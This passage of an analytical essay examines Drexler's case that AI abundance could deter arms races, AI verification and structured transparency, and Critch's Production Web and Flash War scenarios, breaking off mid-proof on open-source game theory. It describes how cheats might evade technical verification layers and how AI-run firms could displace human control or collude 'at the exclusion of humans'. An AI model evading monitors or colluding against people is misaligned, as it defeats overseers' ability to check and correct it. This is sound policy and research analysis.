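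Whether abundance deters an actor from grabbing a larger share depends on how much growth a single failed attempt puts at risk. A thousandfold expansion amounts to about 17 rounds of 50% growth. If a failed grab forfeits only the current round's growth, the chance of success needed to justify trying is 41% in every round, far below the 92% needed if failure forfeits the whole expansion. Knowing that all 17 rounds are coming doesn't raise this threshold, because an actor who fails in the first can still benefit from the other 16. At the 3.5% a year that Drexler gives as the typical rate of world growth, an actor who risks one year's growth for a lasting 90% share should try at any chance of success above about 6%.

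Drexler expects events to force a single large decision on governments. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he assumes that they will keep competing for now, because proposing anything else would be unrealistic. Meanwhile, analysts draw up contingency plans, and unofficial talks between rival countries uncover common ground. When mounting danger discredits the policy of competition, governments can use these plans to change course quickly. This is a plausible account of how large policy changes sometimes happen, but it requires that nobody has already taken a series of small steps that together prove decisive.

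### Why nobody can count on winning

The calculations so far treat the chance of success as known. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no state can have justified confidence in its own chances. Experts disagree about what present systems can do, and forecasts based on computing hardware keep failing as algorithms become more efficient. Sudden leaps become more likely as AI takes over more of AI research. States also know little about each other. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years until 2023. Even a technical lead might not bring victory, since weapons that work in trials often fail against an enemy who adapts. Nobody can tell whether these uncertainties will be resolved later.

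This kind of uncertainty can support a bargain even without abundance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that parties who dislike risk, and whose fortunes don't rise and fall together, can in principle find a risk-sharing deal they both prefer to none. Suppose each of two rivals has an even chance of ending up with 90% or 10%. On the logarithmic measure, that gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed share of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. Each rival should accept any split that gives it more than 30%, so any split between 30/70 and 70/30 should be acceptable to both.

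The room for a deal disappears if both rivals are overconfident. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will want a share of at least 58%, and no division can satisfy both. Drexler's claim is about *justifiable* confidence, but governments act on whatever confidence they have. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise concedes that an actor who expects to win might rationally prefer the race. It also argues that if capabilities improve faster than anyone can verify their safety, the winner may deploy a system it can't control and lose as a result, which may be more persuasive to such an actor.

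AI Impacts, a research group, cautions that people can act as though they were in a chess tournament when no tournament exists. Many companies and governments are hurrying to build AI, but this does not show that hurrying best serves their own interests. Anyone who gives up on coordination because rivals are racing has assumed that it does.

Drexler's argument has a timing problem. He writes that confidence in winning will be impossible "until late in the game—if at all", but he also expects governments to change course late in the game. If the uncertainty clears before they do, the leader will know it is winning when it decides whether to share. Drexler answers that this would be dangerous for the leader too, because a nuclear-armed rival that saw itself losing might strike first. He raises the possibility of a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected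 electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly injuring anyone.

A leader might not believe such a threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, criticises a related proposal that rivals should deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The first objection doesn't apply to Drexler's nuclear example, but the second does, because the uncertainty that makes a race look like a bad bet also makes it hard to know when to stop a rival from winning one.

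Uncertainty can also start a war that nobody wants. In the "Flash War" story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each threatens all-out annihilation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and everybody dies. In Critch's second version, humans read the system's output before they retaliate, and the malfunction misleads them. Neither country was trying to seize anything, so the promise of a thousandfold expansion would not have deterred either of them.

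### Using pressure to get cooperation

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler considers two great powers that can each pursue defensive stability or domination, and assigns rough values to the outcomes. He does not expect governments to cooperate just because it would be good for them.

| | B pursues defensive stability | B pursues domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A pursues defensive stability** | A +95, B +95 | A −100, B +100 |
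| **A pursues domination** | A +100, B −100 | ±100 for both, unknown in advance |

Drexler argues that abundance makes winning outright worth only slightly more than cooperating. He thinks states would choose cooperation if they were well informed and confident in each other, but that they don't because they believe it is impossible. No state will accept subordination either, so the arms race looks like the only realistic option.

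Drexler names three obstacles to cooperation: ignorance of what defensive technology could do, military institutions built around winning and losing, and fear that the other side will exploit any concession. He proposes that whichever power understands the situation first should put pressure on the other. This pressure would push the adversary into an arrangement that also serves its own interests, rather than extract something from it as ordinary coercion does. Some officials on the other side would presumably agree with the aim, so a public confrontation would be counterproductive. He would welcome the same pressure from the adversary in return.

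Drexler wants A to press B with a warning rather than a threat, a distinction he borrows from Thomas Schelling, the theorist of nuclear strategy. A threat is a promise to punish, and it may not be believable if carrying it out would also hurt the side that made it. A warning is a statement of what will happen anyway, such as "If you attack us, we will defend ourselves." Drexler wants A to warn B that an unrestrained arms race could destroy both countries, and to back the warning with open technical analysis that B can check. If B understands that mutual defence is feasible and still refuses, A can reasonably suspect hostile intentions and arm itself further.

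The table is less encouraging than Drexler suggests. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A gets −100 by cooperating and an average of about zero by seeking domination too, assuming winning and losing are equally likely. Each side therefore does better by seeking domination, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. More trust does not solve it, because A gains by seeking domination even when it is certain that B will cooperate.

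Detection could make cooperation rational. Suppose B can respond in time whenever it catches A preparing to dominate, so that A ends up in the arms race and averages zero. A then gains by cheating only if it has more than a 95% chance of going unnoticed, so a monitoring system that caught just over one attempt in twenty would be enough. That conclusion relies heavily on the narrow gap between 95 for cooperating and 100 for dominating, though, and Drexler admits in a footnote that the gap may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national territory. If domination were worth 200 to A, the system would have to catch more than half of all attempts.

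*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats rival AI companies in much the same way. Companies have more reason to cooperate today if they expect rivals to reciprocate cooperation and retaliate against betrayal. Cooperation is harder when winning is worth much more than losing. Abundance could narrow that gap, provided the loser gets a decent share.

The pressure Drexler describes must also look different from an ordinary bid for supremacy. In the same essay, he writes that amid so much uncertainty, seeking peace through strength is in practice indistinguishable from seeking offensive superiority. If A arms itself to push B towards mutual defence, B may see only that A is arming. Warnings and open analysis help a little, but B needs some way to check what A is building.

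### Why the argument fits states better than firms

The firms in the Production Web make many small decisions, such as whether to let the software approve this week's purchases or whether to drop a slow supplier, rather than one large choice between accepting a fair share and trying to seize more. If removing a human check would enlarge a firm's share of the economy by 1%, the gain is about 0.01 on the logarithmic measure. Even if the firm expects a thousandfold expansion, removing the check is still worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of losing that expansion.

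Now suppose it adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and a thousand firms each do the same. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing the expansion is about 63%, and the firms' gains in share cancel out. Each board's decision makes sense on its own, even though it would be absurd for the firms to make this choice jointly. Telling the boards about the coming abundance changes nothing, because they had already factored it into their decisions.

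Firms can also go out of business and lose everything, while a state that falls behind in a race usually still has its land and people, and might well keep a tenth of a much larger world economy. Drexler measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so each further gain matters less and a secure actor should be cautious. But the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so by the same measure a firm that faces certain ruin should accept almost any gamble that gives it a chance to survive.

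Large investors who own shares in every company most resemble the states in Drexler's argument. They gain nothing when one of their firms takes business from another, and they lose heavily if the expansion fails, so they ought to favour restraint by all of their firms. But they would have to get rival firms to hold back together, and competition law may obstruct this, as it does for Critch's boards.

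Governments don't always behave like the states in Drexler's model. A country that relaxes one more reporting rule to attract automated companies, as some do in Critch's version with automated banks, makes the same kind of small, repeated choice as a firm. The abundance Drexler describes may therefore keep two superpowers from fighting over AI without stopping them from competing for automated industry. Shulman's point about a few governments with the power to force a slowdown still holds, but they would have to recognise this competition as a shared danger, which is hard to do while their economies are booming.

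The fastest Production Web story contains a successful bargain of the kind Drexler hopes for. Three organisations are building factories everywhere, and one has a lead. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. Humanity dies out anyway, because it was not a party to the deal. Earlier in the story, the organisations give many homeowners free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to discourage them from supporting regulation. The homeowners are much better off and have little reason to resist, as the arithmetic of the 10% share would suggest. Drexler's reasoning gives rivals grounds to be fair to anyone who could endanger the expansion, but no comparable grounds to be fair to anyone else.

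### Status and power over others

Drexler gives two further reasons to expect less conflict in a richer world: people can get enough of some things, and information can be shared without anyone having less of it. Abundance does less to reduce conflict over goods whose value depends on rank, but he thinks it still helps a little, since large differences in wealth can coexist with a high standard of living for everyone. In his talk, he imagines a world where billionaires are still on top and build starships, while the poorest people have orbital spacecraft.

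This would satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but not people who want to improve it. For an actor that cares only about its share, growth has no value if it is split equally, because its share stays the same. If a failed attempt to take more would only restore the equal split, such an actor should try however small the chance of success. Few governments think this way about everything, but many do about something. Drexler says that in a future of great abundance, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. He is probably right about the resources, but the rival claimants also care about who controls the sea, and abundance would not let each of them control it.

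The desire for power over others is even harder to accommodate, and Drexler calls it "problematic". Unlike status, domination is incompatible with a deal that leaves everyone rich and secure, because it requires somebody else to be insecure. No amount of wealth compensates a ruler for subjects who can safely ignore him. Drexler proposes defences strong enough to make one actor's resources harmless to another, which would stop such a ruler without satisfying his desire for power.

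### What Drexler leaves open

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler for more than a decade and recommends him, calls this approach "strategic judo" in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. Drexler tries to change the situation so that the powerful will push towards good outcomes for their own reasons, rather than telling governments how to handle AI.

Cotton-Barratt also lists questions that Drexler says little about because they are not his main concern, though he touches on several. When would people want agents, even with plenty of powerful AI systems that aren't agents? How concentrated will the economy become if only a few players can afford the largest models? Which effects of AI will come first? At what points could AI development go in different directions, and which technical or policy work would do the most good?

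Someone who believes that a small lead will decide everything has a motive to stop choosing among plans and instead give an open-ended goal to an AI agent that can act on its own. Abundance is supposed to remove this motive, but firms facing ruin would still have it.

Drexler partly addresses the order of events in a footnote to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. He expects provably secure software first, then tools for selective transparency, then enormous productive capacity, and finally the mass deployment of defensive systems, which depends on the other three. In that order, some actor may be able to mass-produce weapons before anyone has built the defences that would make them useless. Until those defences exist, peace would depend only on verification and on actors accepting that abundance makes cooperation rational.

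Economic concentration may be the most serious omission. The calculations above began with two actors who each held half, and a deal that preserves relative wealth multiplies both halves by a thousand, as it does the wealth of a person who owns a house or some shares. A worker who lives on wages and owns nothing would still own nothing, and may lose the wages too once machines do the work. The deal would make that worker better off only if it changed who owns what, and Drexler's arithmetic gives the wealthy no reason to agree to that unless the worker could otherwise put the expansion at risk.

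## Structured transparency as a basis for stable cooperation

Abundance may give rival governments a reason to stop racing, but a government that stops is in danger if its rival secretly continues. Even two governments that only want to be left alone can end up in an arms race. One buys missiles to deter an attack. The other can't tell whether they are for deterrence or a first strike, so it buys more of its own, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

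Drexler proposes that rivals first negotiate what to disclose, so that each can see the other is not preparing to attack. They would then use AI-driven production to deploy enough defensive systems to make an attack pointless, and verify that the systems are defensive. He concedes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that verification may not be strictly necessary, since deterrence has kept nuclear powers from war. But he considers deterrence fragile, and its failure could be catastrophic.

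### Defence in overwhelming numbers

Drexler thinks the common question of whether a technology favours attack or defence is misleading, because it assumes that both sides deploy on roughly the same scale. Suppose an interceptor stops an incoming missile only one time in five. With one interceptor per missile, 80% of the missiles get through. With fifty per missile, each succeeding or failing independently, about one missile in 70,000 gets through.

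The defence works only while interceptors far outnumber missiles. Factories that can build fifty interceptors per missile can probably build many missiles too, so each side needs to know what the other's factories are making. A country that finished its defences first could attack and then shoot down whatever its damaged enemy fired back, so Drexler calls for coordinated deployment. He thinks this might take years rather than decades, or only months in a fast scenario. The inspection equipment would itself need inspecting, but he believes the parties can build up confidence from an imperfect start.

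Missiles are a fairly easy case for Drexler's approach. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warned in August 2026 that defences in some fields may not be ready in time, and noted that AI models can already design working viral genomes. Even a vast capacity to manufacture vaccines doesn't help until somebody has designed one. Software suits the approach better, because a repair can be copied with almost no effort. IFP supports a three-year national effort to use frontier AI to find and patch flaws in open-source code before attackers exploit them.

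### Controlling what an inspector learns

Disclosure is risky because whoever shares information can no longer control how the recipient uses it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Drexler co-wrote, calls this the copy problem. Structured transparency is meant to let inspectors get an answer without getting the data behind it. Drexler describes the tools for this in *Security without Dystopia*. A country could combine them to let foreign inspectors check its AI data centres.

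Redaction removes identifying details. The inspectors might see how long each computing job ran, but not which company ran it. This is weak protection on its own, since an analyst who knows which company has just bought 50,000 chips can probably guess whose job it was.

Rate limits cap how many questions the inspectors can ask, which rules out mass collection and makes them concentrate on the most important questions. Query filters restrict what they can ask. For example, a filter might let them ask whether a job exceeded the agreed size, but not what it was for. A filter can fail badly without a rate limit. If the inspectors can ask whether a job was larger than any number they choose, twenty yes-or-no answers will locate its size within a millionth of the possible range.

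Time windows let a country control when information becomes available. It could release records from a military data centre a year late, when they are no use for planning an attack but can still expose a lie. It could also open recent records while keeping older ones sealed.

Encryption can split a key among several parties so that a sensitive record opens only if the host country, the inspecting country and a neutral body all agree. But a host with part of the key can block an inspection it has reason to fear, so refusal must have consequences. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as presumed evidence of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

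AI pattern detection is the most ambitious of these tools. An AI system inside a secure boundary reads everything and follows any lead, but can report only certain kinds of findings. In Drexler's domestic example, the system looks for plots involving bombs or bioterrorism, and strong evidence of a threat unlocks wider access for human investigators, much as a subpoena would. IFP describes a stricter version for rival countries. A trusted AI inspector examines the other side's systems, gives the shortest sufficient answer, such as "no breach of the agreement", and then has its memory wiped. This would reveal very little, but both governments would have to trust that neither had tampered with the inspector.

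Versions of most of these tools are already in use. Banks search anonymised transactions for signs of fraud, and census offices limit the number and type of queries researchers can run on their data. Drexler also cites the agreement between the US and the Soviet Union to allow surveillance flights over each other's military sites, with limits on the cameras and the number of flights. He accepts that larger systems will be more complex and have more points of attack.

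### One question about a missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for an inspection limited to a single question. Early in the negotiations, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

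The treaty's inspectors used a narrower tool, a radiation detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The detector could tell them apart because their different warhead arrangements gave off different patterns of neutrons.

A raw neutron reading still contains more than a yes or a no. A stricter device, which revealed only the answer, could work like this:

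1. Both countries build the detector together and agree on the pattern that identifies an SS-20.
2. The host brings a closed missile canister to the detector.
3. Sealed electronics compare the reading with the agreed pattern and switch on a red or a green light.
4. The electronics erase the reading, and both countries check that nothing remains.

The inspector learns whether the canister holds a banned missile but nothing about how the permitted missile works. But testing every canister that leaves a factory reveals how many missiles the factory produces, which the Soviet Union also wanted to keep secret. Testing a few canisters at random would hide most of that information.

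Random tests can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose one canister in twenty holds a banned missile. With Drexler's payoffs for two great powers, a chance of detection just above 5% gives cheating a lower expected payoff than complying, and two tests provide that chance. If domination were worth twice as much, fifteen tests would be enough.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman give the main objection to relying on disclosure. An inspection that shows whether a state is arming may also show where it is weak. In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and if it doesn't succeed, the watcher detects the attempt with probability *τ*. The first state will refrain from secretly arming if

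*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *S* is the most the watcher can offer for compliance, *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The state loses the reward if its attempt is detected, or if the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Better detection raises the left side, so a deal needs some minimum level of transparency.

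Openness also has a maximum, beyond which the watcher does better by using what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces than by honouring the deal. If the minimum is higher than this maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The US government took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

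Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count as they were being built, but failed to limit air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted them because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have lost confidence in Britain's promise of help against Germany.

These cases show that governments took the danger seriously, but not that they would have reached agreements without it. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided, but this assumes that Washington mainly wanted disarmament rather than a new government in Baghdad. Better instruments don't fully explain the INF Treaty, because Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

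AI data centres pose the same problem for inspectors as Saddam's palaces did, because one building can hold both permitted and secret work. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that better AI analysis lets the inspecting country infer more from the same records. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. The host then discloses less, the inspecting country becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the host grows more worried. Records that are safe to share today may also reveal more to future AI systems.

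Drexler could answer Coe and Vaynman with their own model. In it, if inspection reveals nothing useful for an attack, a deal is possible however tempting it is to cheat. A tool that revealed only evidence of compliance would therefore remove the obstacle they describe.

### How far AI verification has come

The most detailed design is in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. A data centre would record cryptographic commitments to its code and data as it runs. A commitment is a short string that does not reveal the original but lets anyone who later receives the original check that it is unaltered. The owner would then bring the original data to a neutral data centre that the rival countries have built and guard together. Computers there would check the data against the commitments and run the agreed tests, and only the results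 would leave the building. The inspecting country could keep some of the tests secret.

The report describes two ways to make the commitments. One uses security features already present in some leading AI chips. This would be quicker to introduce, but nobody can fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it. The other puts simpler devices into the data centre's network, where they record commitments to all traffic. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months. That timeline looks optimistic for the whole scheme, since they also say that the scheme's cost and difficulty at scale are unknown, and they list a realistic plan for the neutral data centre as future work.

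They rate example agreements as follows.

| Agreement | Verifiable now | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

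The last row is a problem for Drexler's plan, which requires states to verify that deployed systems are defensive. Harack and colleagues expect the least progress on verifying mobile weapons that run AI. A country could show that it had trained no forbidden model and still be unable to show what its drones would do. Limits on the number or range of the drones might be easier to check than limits on their software.

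Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification for rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but they work only if enough people know about the cheating and one of them is willing to report it.

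Research in 2026 has advanced some parts of structured transparency. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides must trust, though someone still has to compare the record with the rules. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a power meter alone can miss a lot of hidden computation, and that no verifier can yet make all the additional checks needed to catch it. Ideally, a check would be quick and reveal nothing beyond its result, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites mathematical limits on quick checks of computations that consult outside sources, even when privacy isn't required.

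Daley also cites a study that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. The study and the INF detector are decent evidence that inspectors can learn the answer to one well-defined question without learning much else. They don't show that a whole inspection system would protect secrets for years against a hostile state, which could combine the official answers with satellite images and stolen documents.

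IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for an AI company but a large one for a university laboratory. IFP also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team has cheated. The contest would test verification much better than another design on paper would. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for undeclared data centres.

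AI 2040, a plan that envisages a US–Chinese agreement on AI development, recommends publishing nearly all frontier AI research, including algorithms and experiments, while protecting the trained models themselves. Outsiders could then judge whether research was safe, and companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves. The plan also considers three alternatives: letting only auditors see the research and publishing redacted reports, confining researchers and auditors inside a sealed site, and halting large-scale research altogether. Its rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under full publication, 47% with redacted reports and 14% from a sealed site.

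Publishing the algorithms removes the need to protect them from inspectors. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this settles the question the two countries would fight over in China's favour. Washington would probably refuse a deal that gave Beijing American algorithms and time to catch up, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

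No instrument can determine how much doubt a government should tolerate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspection. Time is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has serious gaps.

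### The Flash War with better monitoring

In Critch's Flash War, one country uses an AI to watch the other's arsenal, and the AI malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watcher may miss secret arming but never sees arming where there is none. They say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their conclusions. That is reasonable when the response to an alarm is sanctions, but much less so when it is annihilation.

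Suppose each country's system checks for an attack every minute and raises a false alarm once in a billion checks. The chance that at least one of the two systems will raise a false alarm over 50 years is about 5%. Now suppose neither country retaliates until a second sensor, installed at its rival's launch sites and inspected by both, confirms the attack. If that sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand, the 50-year risk of retaliation over a false alarm falls to about one in 19,000. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, which may not be true if they run the same faulty software.

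A second sensor would also help the humans in Critch's other version, who believe the malfunctioning system's output, by giving them something to compare it with. But several of Drexler's tools would hinder a response to an attack that lasts minutes. A record that opens after a year would be useless, and a permission that needs three governments may come too late. The countries could agree to lift some restrictions in an emergency, but then either could fake one to learn where the other's missiles are. The sensor would have to confirm that nothing had launched without revealing where the launchers are.

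Each government would also worry that a real attack might disable the second sensor. If it could lose all its missiles while waiting for confirmation, it may choose to retaliate on the first alarm. Monitoring without strong defences therefore reduces false alarms but leaves governments in a hurry to act on them. A country that expects to stop nearly every incoming missile can wait to find out whether an attack is real. Drexler's remedy thus works quite well against the Flash War once both monitoring and strong defences are in place.

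### A Production Web with complete records

In the Production Web scenario, auditors lose the paper trail when automated companies switch to digital currencies. Even if structured transparency restored the trail and let inspectors query every contract, payment and design without exposing trade secrets, the inspectors would still have to know what to ask. The INF detector worked because both countries knew what an SS-20 missile was. In the Production Web, no single contract is the equivalent of a banned missile, and each may be lawful and profitable.

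Suppose a rule allows each company to use up to 0.2% of the water in a river that supplies a city. If a thousand companies each take 0.1%, they use up the whole river, but an inspector who checks them one at a time finds no violations. Structured transparency tools could detect the problem, because a secure system can add up everyone's use without revealing any company's share. But this would work only if the negotiators had allowed questions about totals and someone had thought to ask about water.

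Inspectors would need to see how much farmland, drinking water and breathable air remain, and how fast each is shrinking. They would also need to know how much of what the companies make reaches people, and whether people could still feed themselves if a particular company stopped operating. Some of these are physical quantities that inspectors can measure without reading any contracts. These measurements would show that something was going wrong, but probably not which of a billion transactions to change.

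Understanding the cause is harder than seeing the effect. A purchase of farmland may make sense only as part of a deal among forty suppliers, negotiated by software that weighed thousands of alternatives. An AI inspector could trace the deal and summarise it for officials, but they would have to trust a summary they couldn't check, much as Critch's boards trust their management software. If the inspector were allowed to report only breaches of the agreement, it might correctly report none while the water ran out. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that verifying that a developer kept a model below a size limit doesn't show that the limit achieves its purpose.

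Detecting a dangerous process does not ensure that anyone can stop it. Daley observes that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning. In Critch's story, people eventually understand the danger, but by then they depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs, so closing the facilities would be dangerous even if somebody could. A regular drill, in which a government shuts down an important plant and checks that people still have food and power, would reveal this dependence earlier than any audit of contracts.

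Drexler's strong defences could make the problem worse. Systems that protect automated factories from a foreign army may also protect them from the government that once controlled them. That government could keep a way to switch the factories off, but its rivals would then have a strong reason to look for it. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through verification hardware. This would make the switch harder to abuse, but it would also let any one of those parties keep the factories running by withholding approval.

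## Critch's case for research on bargaining between AI-run organisations

Inspectors could show every board what its rivals were doing, but the boards would still need an agreement for the inspectors to check. The boards in the Production Web never reach one. Critch considers this the central point of the story, and he told his critics that he should have written "bargaining failure" in it more often.

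Suppose the boards of two rival companies can each keep or drop regular meetings with its automated chief executive. If both keep the meetings, each board rates the outcome at 2. If both drop them, each rates it at 1. If only one drops them, that board gets 3 and its rival gets 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both boards drop the meetings and get 1 each instead of 2.

The companies in the story routinely make deals with each other, but an agreement to keep people in charge is harder to reach than a deal to buy steel. The price of steel is a single number, and the buyer can count what arrives. An agreement to keep people in charge needs a definition of "in charge", a way for each company to see inside the other, and a way to deal with a firm that is already ahead and would rather not stop. Critch concludes that one more careful researcher would do more good by working on bargaining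 than on making individual systems obey their owners, because large technology companies already fund work on obedience. He says he would change his mind if they stopped. Christiano, who reads the story as an alignment failure, disagreed with Critch's conclusion.

### The fields Critch recommends

In November 2020, Critch published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which gives ten existing fields scores out of ten for how much they could help humanity survive advanced AI and for how neglected they were. He calls the scores entirely subjective. The table shows the fields relevant to bargaining, with preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want) for comparison.

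| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect he expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI systems by trial and error in a shared environment. Critch is most interested in cases where the systems train separately, have competing goals and can communicate, because these most resemble software from rival companies. Such experiments could show whether negotiating systems reach a deal or stay in conflict before anyone lets them run a steelworks. He still gives the field a score of only 2, because he expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even the work on cooperation could help machines collude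 "at the exclusion of humans".

Computational social choice uses algorithms to turn many parties' preferences into one decision. Suppose five boards must agree on how many hours of human review a major deal should get, and they want 1, 5, 7, 20 and 30 hours. The average is 12.6 hours, but the board that wants 20 can raise it to 20 by asking for 57. The median is 7, and no board can bring it closer to its own wish by exaggerating. Using a rule like the median removes one reason for talks to break down, which is that nobody believes what the others are asking for. Critch hopes the field will eventually produce what he calls an algorithmic social contract, a widely acceptable set of principles that algorithms must follow in their dealings with human society.

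An agreement also has to settle who gives up what. If one company makes decisions in an hour and its rival takes a day, a rule that both must take twice as long preserves the faster company's advantage, while a rule that nobody may decide in less than a day removes it. Each company can call the rule it prefers fair. Fairness researchers try to define fairness as conditions that software can meet. They have produced several competing definitions, which doesn't bother Critch much. He thinks people fight less when things are fairer, and he is glad that technical researchers have started on the problem. That is a reason to fund the field, but it is little help to two companies that use different definitions.

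Interpretability research makes the reasoning of AI systems easier for people to follow. Critch thinks its most important use may be between institutions, because organisations that rely heavily on AI could become too opaque to one another to cooperate. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Critch expects this to matter also in an economy of AI services of the kind Drexler describes, since somebody would have to keep track of the many agents using those services.

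Critch wants the work to start early because a company can easily dismiss a demand as technically impossible when the solution is ten years of research away, but less easily when it is a year away or already exists. Similarly, boards can hardly make a pact to follow a rule that nobody knows how to check.

### Programs that read each other's code

Openness between institutions seems the most promising item on Critch's list, and mathematicians can study it in an extreme form. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses open-source game theory to analyse programs that read each other's complete source code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. They choose only once, so neither can punish the other later.

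An earlier solution, by Moshe Tennenholtz, was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It works, but one changed character in the code is enough to end the cooperation. Critch and his co-authors use programs that reason about each other instead:

- **DUPOC**, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one of at most *k* characters, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.
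- **CUPOD**, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", searches for a proof that the other program will defect. If it finds one of at most *k* characters, it defects. Otherwise it cooperates.

The limit *k* represents how thoroughly a program searches for a proof. Against an opponent that always defects, CUPOD with a limit of ten characters cooperates, and does worse than if it had defected, because no proof of the opponent's defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

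When DUPOC plays against a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is counterintuitive because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the reasoning seems to go in circles, with both proof searches failing and both programs defecting. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, and after five minutes of discussion around 95% of them wrongly answered that both programs would defect.

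The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let □*C* mean "there is a proof of *C*". The theorem is that if you can prove □*C* → *C*, meaning that a proof of *C* would make *C* true, then you can prove *C*. This doesn't help with most statements, because you can't prove □*C* → *C* without already knowing *C*. It helps with DUPOC because anyone who reads its code can see that a proof of cooperation would cause cooperation.

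With *C* standing for "both programs cooperate", the argument goes like this:

1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, that means "If Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logic permits sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
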